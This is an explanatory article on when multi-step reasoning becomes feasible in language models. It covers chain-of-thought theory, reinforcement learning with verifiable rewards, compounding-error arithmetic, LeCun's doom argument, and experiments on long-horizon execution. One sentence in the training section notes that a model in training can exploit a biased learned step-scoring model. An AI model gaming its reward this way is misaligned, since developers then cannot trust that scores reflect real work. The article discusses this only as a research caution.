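# When multi-step reasoning becomes feasible in language models

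## What multi-step reasoning is and how models are trained for it

Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through a series of intermediate results, each of which depends on earlier ones. Proofs work this way, and so does adding two long numbers on paper. Language models did this badly for years. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues noted in *Show Your Work* (2021) that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. "Reasoning models", starting with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, appeared in 2024 and 2025. They write long solutions before they answer, and often get them right. A popular explanation for this improvement is that models had become reliable enough at each step.

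### Tokens, steps and chains of thought

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that pass the sequence through a stack of layers. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network's own computation is deterministic, and chance enters only with the random draw (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). As a result of this draw, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

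A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes between the question and its answer. Since every new token goes back into the input, later computation can use whatever the chain contains. Long addition shows why this helps. Here is 128 + 367:

| Column | Carry in | Sum | Digit written | Carry out | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
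| Tens | 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 9 | 0 | 95 |
| Hundreds | 0 | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | 4 | 0 | 495 |

Each row is a step, meaning one unit of work in the chain. A step is usually much longer than a token. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) includes a detailed prompt for this same sum, in which the tens column alone takes about thirty symbols because the line restates the digits still to add, the answer so far and the carry. In other tasks, a step may be a deduction, a lookup or a call to a software tool, and may run to hundreds of tokens. Because there is no natural unit, an error rate "per step" means little unless the step is defined.

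The written digits serve as working memory. When the model reaches the tens column, it needs two digits and a carry, and all three are already in the text. Nye and colleagues named this kind of written working a "scratchpad". They also suggested that small inaccuracies in the network's internal numbers are less likely to build up from column to column, because a written carry is exactly 0 or 1.

They tested the idea by training models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models that wrote out their working could do such sums. Models that had to answer at once failed at every size. On sums of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the direct models failed completely, while the scratchpad models kept improving with size. (Early work on chains of thought in general also found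 that they helped only large models.)

### What written steps add

Long addition doesn't strictly require a chain, because a circuit can work out all the carries in parallel. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites the known result that very shallow circuits can sum even a long list of long numbers. Written working made addition easier to learn, but some other problems do appear to require a chain because of the model's architecture.

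In one pass through the network, each layer can use only what the layer below has computed, so the number of layers limits how many operations can happen in sequence before the next token comes out. A longer input lets the network do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. When the model writes a token, that token is fed back into the first layer, and the next pass can build on it. A chain of T tokens therefore gives the model T passes in sequence.

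Complexity theory makes the point precise. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows, their size grows no faster than a polynomial, and their gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰, under realistic limits on numerical precision. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much changes when the model may first write some number of tokens, for an input of length n:

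- If the number grows like the logarithm of n, little changes. The model stays within the problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the model can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. The construction is quite concrete: each written token names the current state, the network fetches the next input symbol, and from the two it computes the next state.
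- If it grows like a polynomial in n, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can use T written tokens to compute whatever a circuit of T gates can, with each token recording the output of one gate. Their main example is the composition of permutations, which is like working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of shuffles. A person can do this easily by noting the order of the cups after every shuffle, and a transformer can do it by writing down the order in the same way.

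We only know that a transformer *without* a chain of thought cannot track a long enough list of shuffles of five objects if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits with two-input gates can solve. Tracking these shuffles is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a constant-depth circuit for it would make the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question.

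The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, and for any particular length a deep enough network may manage without a chain. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many moves networks of different depths could track without one. The researchers trained small transformers on a problem related to the cup problem, with 60 possible answers, so that a guess is right one time in 60. Without a chain, a two-layer network could track about the first 8 moves, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. Four-layer networks that wrote one intermediate result per move were always right at lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to chance. This fits the theory, because meaningless tokens add more parallel computation but no depth.

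He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models on mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that the problems need a chain, because nobody knows how well a shallow computation could do on competition mathematics. A model that has learned to take its answer from a chain may also do badly without one, even on problems that another model could answer directly.

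### How models learn to write them

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continues a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name and then drifts into senators, executive orders and calendar facts. A base model can often produce something that resembles a worked solution because its training text includes many of them, but pretraining does not reward it for reaching the right answer.

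Developers can then apply supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on a smaller set of chosen examples. For reasoning, these are worked solutions written by people or by another model. The scratchpad experiments on addition used this method. It teaches every step directly, but someone has to supply the steps, and the model trains on solutions it did not produce. The second drawback seems to matter. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared fine-tuning a model on correct solutions sampled only from the starting model with fine-tuning it on correct solutions sampled afresh from the model as it improved. The two methods did about equally well early on, but fresh sampling did clearly better later.

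In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward scores the individual steps. Before 2024, the score for a language model usually came from a second network trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces this network with an automatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key.

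*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR. In one update on one problem, the program samples a group of attempts from the current model, say eight. It checks the final answers and finds two right and six wrong, so two attempts get a reward of 1 and six get 0. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The update then changes the network's parameters so that the tokens of the right attempts become slightly more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the wrong ones slightly less, in proportion to the advantage. The original version also limits how much one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and penalises drift from a reference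 model.

If a fraction q of the attempts in a group succeed, the formula gives each success an advantage of √((1 − q)/q), which is larger when successes are rarer. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, where a lone success would get an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13. When all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

How often that happens depends on the pass rate, the share of single attempts that succeed. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts on a problem with pass rate q,

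pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 64 attempts contains at least one success about 47% of the time. At 0.1%, this falls to 6%, and most of the computation spent on the problem is wasted.

Outcome rewards can also penalize sound steps. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same credit, so when a solution has nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth, all ten are penalized. Training then has to rely on the expectation that, over many attempts, sound steps will appear more often in solutions that reach the right answer.

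Process rewards are meant to fix this by giving each step its own credit. An answer key is hard to exploit, but step scores usually come from a learned model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such a model can be biased and that the model in training can exploit it. One alternative is to stop a solution partway, sample several continuations from that point and count how many reach the right answer. Singh and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the same number of updates, the model trained this way was 1.5 points more accurate than one trained with plain GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all the tokens generated, and with equal token budgets it finished 14.3 points behind (7.8 behind at equal training time). The solutions in that experiment were at most 380 tokens long. With a limit of 768, the gap at equal token budgets was 6.6 points, so the result may not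 hold for chains of hundreds of steps.

### Three senses of "feasible"

A long chain of reasoning can be feasible for a model in three senses: some setting of the network's parameters would carry out the procedure (representation), an actual model carries it out with few enough errors to reach the end (execution), or training could find the procedure from the available signal (learning). Feasibility in one sense doesn't guarantee feasibility in the others. The theorems on written steps concern representation, and Merrill and Sabharwal state that their positive results do not imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well.

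A model can fail to carry out a multi-step computation even when it can represent it. He et al. described their 60-answer problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object, and gave it to Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. The prompt listed the result of every rotation from every orientation, so each step was a lookup. Using its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Small transformers trained only on this problem handled 128 steps.

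Learning can also fail. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a puzzle in which the model must follow a path through a graph to its end. A one-layer transformer can solve it by naming one point after another, but they proved that, in a simplified setting, training on final-answer rewards becomes infeasible for long paths if the training data contain too few short paths. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, assumed a model that already has every individual skill and only has to learn when to use each. A reward on the final answer can still lead it to settle on the wrong combination.

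The popular explanation for the reasoning models is that single steps had become reliable enough. This mainly concerns execution, but it also matters for learning, since a model that almost never completes a chain correctly almost never earns a reward. Reliable steps are not enough for learning, however, because a model may perform each step well and still get no usable signal about which steps to take.

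## The arithmetic of errors that compound over steps

Suppose that a chain has n steps, that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, and that one wrong step ruins the answer. The chance of getting to the end correctly is then p multiplied by itself n times:

success = pⁿ.

The horizon length H is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to some chosen success rate s. If pᴴ = s, then H × ln p = ln s, and so

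H = ln s / ln p.

| Per-step accuracy (p) | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Horizons are usually stated at a 50% success rate, which makes them too long for users who need more reliability. At a 99% success rate, the same model can handle a chain only about 1/69 as long.

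Accuracy and length have to be measured in the same unit. In the addition prompt where one column took about thirty symbols, 99% accuracy per column requires about 99.97% accuracy per symbol if every symbol has to be right. A 1% error rate per symbol is therefore much worse than a 1% error rate per column.

### Where the threshold is

The error rate per step is e = 1 − p. When e is small, ln p is very close to −e, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/e. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and the horizon does not jump at any error rate.

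The horizon roughly doubles each time the error rate halves, from 3.1 steps at 80% accuracy per step to 6.6 at 90% and 13.5 at 95%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same horizon formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and point to sharp growth above 80% accuracy, but the formula has no threshold there. The curve looks as if it takes off because a graph with accuracy on a linear axis squeezes everything above 99% into the last hundredth of its width.

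If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% per step doubles that length to 138 steps, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a percentage point. Progress on a benchmark of short questions would therefore slow to almost nothing while the length of task the model could complete kept doubling.

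A threshold does appear if we fix the length of the task and let the error rate fall:

| Error rate per step (e) | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A chain of n steps succeeds more than half the time once the per-step error rate falls below about 0.7/n. For 100 steps, the success rate climbs from 10% to 90% as per-step accuracy rises from 97.7% to 99.9%, which looks sudden when plotted against accuracy. But the error rate has to fall 22-fold over that range, or halve about four and a half times, and the factor is nearly the same for any long chain. If developers halved the error rate once a year, a benchmark of 100-step problems would take more than four years to go from 10% to 90%. A benchmark that mixes short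 and long problems would take longer.

The popular account of reasoning models needs to specify the number of steps, because a model with 99% accuracy per step will usually get through 10 steps without an error but almost never through 1,000.

### LeCun's argument that long outputs are doomed

The best-known use of the formula is Yann LeCun's argument against language models as such. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it in posts after a debate at New York University in March 2023. A Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces the posts. Autoregressive models write one token at a time.

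In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) drew a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". LeCun (2024) showed the same slide in a Harvard lecture of the same title, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes a September 2025 talk in which he repeated the claim.

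Even if the formula holds exactly, an output of any given length is likely to succeed if e is small enough. An error rate below 0.1/n is enough for 90% success, and LeCun grants in the posts that training can make e smaller. The required rates are very low when the unit is a token, since a chain of 10,000 tokens succeeds half the time only if e is about 7 in 100,000. Whether that rate is plausible depends on what counts as an error.

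Retellings of the argument often treat every token as either right or wrong, as if only one text were acceptable. This is nearly true of the digits in a sum, but a proof can be worded in many ways. LeCun's own version doesn't need the assumption, because the smaller tree can contain many correct answers.

Someone still has to decide what belongs in that tree. Suppose it contains every sequence that ends in a correct answer. A solution with a slip, a remark that something looks wrong and a repair then never leaves the tree at all. The chance of success is exactly

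(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ),

where eₜ is the chance of leaving at token t, given that the text is still inside. This is just the chain rule of probability and requires no independence. But e now covers only fatal errors, and nobody can estimate it by counting visible mistakes. If e instead counts every mistake, we can measure it, but the formula then assumes that the model never repairs one.

In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called independence between errors "a very strong assumption" but still described the drift as exponential. Independence matters less here than it might seem.

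 Exponential decay needs only that the conditional error rates don't shrink as the chain goes on. When they are small, success is roughly

exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)),

so everything depends on how this sum grows. With a constant error rate it grows in proportion to n, which gives LeCun's curve. If eₜ falls like 1/t, the sum grows like a logarithm and success falls only as a power of n. If the rates fall fast enough for the sum to stay finite, success levels off. If they rise, success falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts.

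Fridman asked whether a model might tend toward the truth because the truth is well represented in its training data. LeCun replied that developers can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that its training prompts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. His reply gives a reason to expect a higher e on unfamiliar questions, but it doesn't show that e stays constant along a chain or that a model can't recover from an error.

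A LessWrong commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* defended the exponential argument in another way. The commenter argued that if the model's distribution differs at all from that of human text, a long sample from the model becomes exponentially less probable under the human distribution than a typical human text of the same length. The post's author replied that the continuations only need to make sense, not nearly copy human text. This seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, because a text can be improbable without containing an error.

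### Unequal steps and decisive tokens

Real chains mix easy and hard steps, but this changes a single chain's chance of success little if the average error rate stays the same. A chain of 100 steps, each with a 1% error rate, succeeds 37% of the time. If 90 of the steps are perfect and the other 10 each have a 10% error rate, the average is still 1% and the chain succeeds 35% of the time.

Differences between problems matter much more. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and has a 2% chance of error per step on the other half. The average error rate is again 1%, but the model succeeds on 57% of problems at 100 steps and 50% at 1,000 steps, compared with the 0.004% that the simple formula predicts at 1,000. A success curve can therefore flatten at long lengths even if the model never repairs its mistakes, which makes hazard rates fitted to real tasks harder to interpret.

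Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy falls as a task goes on, partly because models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context. This self-conditioning makes recovery harder in tasks where a model can recover from an error. It doesn't affect pⁿ, because that formula already counts a chain as failed after the first error.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that only a few tokens are decisive. Their "key tokens" are those that depend on distant context or general knowledge, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. Local grammar and the preceding text largely determine the rest. With k key tokens among n, the model has two error rates:

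success ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The result depends mostly on how k grows. The table below assumes an error rate of 2% on key tokens and none on the others, with ten key tokens in the first hundred.

| Growth of k | Success at 100 tokens | Success at 1,000 tokens | Success at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant tenth of n | 82% | 13% | about 0 |
| Square root of n | 82% | 53% | 13% |
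| Logarithm of n | 82% | 74% | 67% |
| Stays at 10 | 82% | 82% | 82% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n and may stop growing. They call the framework "a synthesis, not a derivation" and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

The evidence they cite does not settle the matter. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If that share is constant, the number of such tokens, k, grows in proportion to the text's length, n, and the decay is still exponential, only slower. For the claim that error rates can fall partway through a text, they cite a LessWrong comment by Gwern that makes an argument but contains no measurements. They also argue that voting between several samples could not help if errors compounded uniformly, but it could, as long as the right answers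 agree and the wrong ones differ from each other.

The error rate on ordinary tokens also has to keep falling. At a constant 1 in 10,000, errors on these tokens alone would reduce the success rate to about 37% over 10,000 tokens. In some tasks, every step is decisive. Following cups through n shuffles, for example, takes n decisive steps, however much easy text surrounds them. The two-rate model reasonably explains why a long essay can succeed despite many small slips, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a long calculation.

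### What recovery does to the horizon

Another comment in the LessWrong thread calls LeCun "trivially wrong" because models can write down a wrong estimate, revise it and end with the right answer. Models can therefore recover from some errors. The benefit depends on how often they do, and a simple mathematical model can estimate it.

Suppose that the model checks each step as soon as it has written it. It notices a fraction d of its errors, redoes those steps with the same error rate e, and checks again. A step ends up wrong if the model misses an error on the first attempt, with probability e(1 − d), or notices one and then misses an error on the second attempt, with probability ed × e(1 − d), and so on. The sum of this series is the effective error rate:

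e(1 − d) / (1 − ed).

If each attempt at a step has an error rate of e = 0.01 and a checker catches a fraction d = 0.9 of the errors, retrying the caught errors lowers the error rate per accepted step to about 0.00101. The 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 687. Each step takes 1.009 attempts on average, so retries add less than 1% to the work, not counting the checking. For small e, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − d), so raising detection from 90% to 99% helps about as much as making the steps ten times more reliable.

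Individual steps don't have to be very reliable if the model notices most of its errors. At 80% accuracy per step, the horizon is 3 steps, but it rises to 56 if the model notices 95% of its errors. The popular account omits this effect when it is based only on raw accuracy per step.

False alarms and correlated errors reduce the gain. If the model also rejects a fraction f of its correct steps and redoes them, the effective error rate becomes

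e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

Errors are correlated when a retry is likely to repeat the mistake. If each retry after a noticed error fails with probability r instead of e, the series sums to e(1 − d) / (1 − rd). The table applies these formulas to a model with an error rate of 1% per step.

| What the checking does | Effective error rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.01 | 69 |
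| Notices 50% of errors | 0.0050 | 138 |
| Notices 90% | 0.0010 | 687 |
| Notices 99% | 0.0001 | 6,860 |
| Notices 90%, rejects 10% of correct steps | 0.0011 | 618 |
| Notices 90%, rejects 50% of correct steps | 0.0020 | 343 |
| Notices 90%, retries after an error fail half the time | 0.0018 | 381 |
| Notices 90%, retries after an error fail 90% of the time | 0.0053 | 131 |

False alarms are fairly harmless here because the model tries again. Even when it rejects half of its correct steps, the main effect is that each step takes about two attempts. False alarms do far more damage if the model responds by replacing a correct step with a wrong one. A false alarm rate of just 1% would then reduce the horizon to 63 steps, below the 69 it had without any checking, even if the model fixed every error it noticed.

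Correlated errors can eliminate the gain from checking and retrying. If every retry repeats the mistake, the model redoes the step until the check misses the error. Checks can also fail together. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would catch 99% between them, but if both miss the same 10%, perhaps because the model has misunderstood a definition, the second check adds nothing.

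This derivation still leads to exponential decay, only at a slower rate. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests a model with a different shape. The chain is either on track or off track, and at every step an off-track chain has some chance c of returning. For a chain that starts on track, the chance of being on track after n steps is

c/(c + e) + e/(c + e) × (1 − c − e)ⁿ.

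With e = 0.01 and c = 0.1, this levels off at 91% as length grows. Miranda proposes fitting both curves to the success rates of models that work with a verifier, such as Lean's proof checker, but reports no data.

The curve stays flat only if every error can be repaired. That is plausible when a model drafts a proof, because it can return to any line, but much less plausible when an agent can delete files or send payments. If each step also carries a small probability u of an irreversible error, the probability of success eventually decays like (1 − u)ⁿ. This is LeCun's formula with u in place of e, and u may be hundreds of times smaller than the rate of visible mistakes.

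### Bounds from imitation learning

Long before language models could write coherent text, robotics researchers studied compounding errors in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Pretraining on human text is a special case of behaviour cloning in which the action is the next token.

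In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell pointed out that a learner's actions affect what it sees next, whereas ordinary supervised learning assumes they don't. If a self-driving car trained on recordings of a careful driver drifts slightly towards the edge of the road, it reaches positions that the recordings don't include and may drift further. Ross and Bagnell derived a bound on the learner's total loss that grows with the square of the number of steps.

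A simple model reproduces the quadratic growth. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step while it is in familiar situations, and gets every step wrong after its first error. That error can come anywhere in the run and spoils about half the steps on average, so the expected number of bad steps in a run of T steps is about εT²/2. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if an error did not affect later steps.

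The T² formula doesn't contradict pⁿ, because it applies when every bad step adds to the total error. If only the final answer counts, the chance of failure is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is never more than εT.

One remedy is DAgger, an algorithm that lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and trains on the answers. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that DAgger's advantage depends on recoverability, the most that a single wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If this amount stays bounded as runs get longer, the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square.

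In the LessWrong thread, the commenter Razied connected this to language models. A chatbot playing chess may wrongly write that a player has lost the queen. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, so the model continues from a position unlike those in its training data and treats the false statement as true. Razied thought the fix would require a dataset of model mistakes with human corrections, many times bigger than the internet. Reinforcement learning provides part of this without human corrections, because the model trains on its own attempts, including those in which it makes a mistake and recovers. But an outcome reward can only strengthen recoveries that the model already produces.

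A later comment in the same thread suggests that different abilities should drift at different rates. Grammar may never break down, because the internet is full of grammatical slips followed by normal text. Scientific reasoning should be more fragile, because papers rarely include the mistakes made along the way. Nobody in the thread tested this, but it would explain why a base model might stay fluent long after its argument has gone wrong.

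Foster and colleagues showed that the dependence on length can disappear even without DAgger. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for training language models, which penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap between the expert's expected reward and the learner's is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

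8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / N.

Here N is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward for a run, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies, or rules for acting, among which training chooses. The horizon does not appear. The result has three main conditions:

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly.
- The steps must share parameters, as they do in a transformer. If each step has its own separate policy, ln|Π| grows with the horizon and the dependence returns.
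- The total reward must stay bounded as runs get longer, as with a single reward for a correct final answer. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R grows with the horizon and so does the gap.

The older analysis bounded the average error per step and then multiplied by the horizon. Foster and colleagues instead bounded the chance that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. For such an expert, this chance is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, so the shift into unfamiliar situations adds no extra factor. In terms of pⁿ, the average chance of a first deviation per step has to fall as demonstrations get longer, so LeCun's assumption that e stays fixed as n grows does not hold here.

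Human writers don't always continue a text in the same way, so they are like experts who act partly at random. For such experts, the bound still doesn't depend on the horizon if the total reward is bounded, but the gap shrinks only as 1/√N. If every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon, and no imitation algorithm can avoid this in general. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the learner's loss did not increase with the horizon. Results for text generation were similar but less clear. These results don't cover a model that must write chains much longer than its demonstrations.

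The condition that some candidate matches the expert is unlikely to hold for a network trained on the whole internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without it. The paper measures error by squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In some cases, the best available model is within ε² of the target, but next-token training picks one whose error is of order ε²H. The error therefore grows with the sequence length H until it reaches a constant.

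Rohatgi and colleagues proved that no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid a factor of order H in the worst case. Another estimator can avoid this factor in principle but is computationally impractical. The result is probably the best theoretical support for LeCun's worry, although it concerns training, not the fact that the model writes one token at a time. The bound also assumes that the model learns only from demonstrations, so it doesn't apply to training with a reward for the final answer, which scores the whole attempt and adds new information.

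## Tests of how many steps a model can carry out

The formula for horizon length assumes that the error rate per step stays the same along the chain. Researchers can test this by keeping a procedure fixed and making the problem longer. Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. A model that fails at a long task may have failed at either, so it helps to supply the procedure in the prompt. The test then mostly measures execution.

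### Early results on multiplication and logic puzzles

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made the best-known early case that transformers fail at long chains of reasoning steps. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing two that are adjacent. Larger versions of these problems need more steps but no new kinds of step. As the problems grew, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%.

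Fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems made it almost perfect on problem sizes it had seen, but it failed on larger ones. A version trained on worked solutions also failed on larger problems. When the researchers traced the mistakes, they found that wrong values usually came from a correct operation on a wrong input, as expected when errors compound. But on one problem size that was new to the model, 82.3% of its correct final answers followed written steps with at least one mistake. The model evidently got many of these answers by some means other than the written steps, so counting errors in the steps would not have predicted its success.

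Dziri and colleagues also proved that, as a chain gets longer, the probability of success tends to at most c/(c + ε), where ε is the error rate per step and c is an upper bound on the chance of recovery. This is the level at which the on-track and off-track model flattens out. They argue that c is much smaller than ε, because a function applied to a wrong input gives the right output only by luck. This argument is reasonable only for a model that doesn't check its work.

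Later models carried out far longer calculations. In 2025, GPT-5 could look up and add more than 2,000 numbers in a single answer.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

That result comes from Sinha and colleagues, whose main experiment was a simpler, turn-by-turn version of the task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the words are "doubt" (−64), "alone" (46) and "adult" (84), the correct replies are −64, −18 and 66. The model is given both the plan, which is the sequence of words, and all the knowledge it needs, which is in the dictionary.

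The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate, and a constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5% or lower to reach it by turn 15. First-turn accuracy therefore did not reliably predict later accuracy. Larger models lasted considerably more turns, although the task requires no more knowledge than the small models had.

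When tested on separate operations, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers, even over long runs. They slowly got worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers given directly in the prompt, and did worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. So multiplying the accuracies of the parts would overestimate the accuracy of the combined step.

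### Why accuracy falls during a run

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The cause could be the length of the context or the model's earlier mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, which is direct evidence of self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell when it contained errors. The researchers suggest that this results from training on next-token prediction, since the most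 likely continuation of a transcript full of mistakes may be another mistake.

Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they write a chain of thought before each reply. With this mode on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern. Alternatively, the models may be less exposed to the pattern, because the software deletes their thinking from earlier turns and the new thinking doesn't refer back to the old answers. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

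A chain of thought alone didn't seem to prevent self-conditioning. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when they reasoned only because they were prompted to, although that test used artificial reasoning in the history, so it isn't a clean comparison.

When asked to check their work, Gemma3 models became more accurate in early turns but then ran out of context because the checks took up so much space. The thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked much better, but this is safe only because the latest total contains everything that matters from earlier turns, which is rarely true of a software project.

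Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in annotated failures of agents on more realistic benchmarks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). This is much weaker evidence than the experiments with injected errors, because an agent that keeps repeating a failed search may simply not have found an alternative.

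In a follow-up experiment, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured which parts of a step deteriorate. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, received 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write the record's position in the sequence, then either copy a code and add two numbers, or flag the code if it had appeared before. Over 20 runs (8,000 steps), the model never got the position wrong. Errors in copying and adding stayed near 0.4% per step, though a moderate rise can't be ruled out. The error rate for flagging repeated codes rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

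Some of this rise came from the task becoming harder. Most late errors were either missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 records earlier, which could occur only late in a run, or new codes that the model flagged as repeats. The model did not miss repeats of codes from 5 or 40 records earlier more often as the run went on. Accuracy can therefore fall because later steps are harder, even if they look the same as earlier ones.

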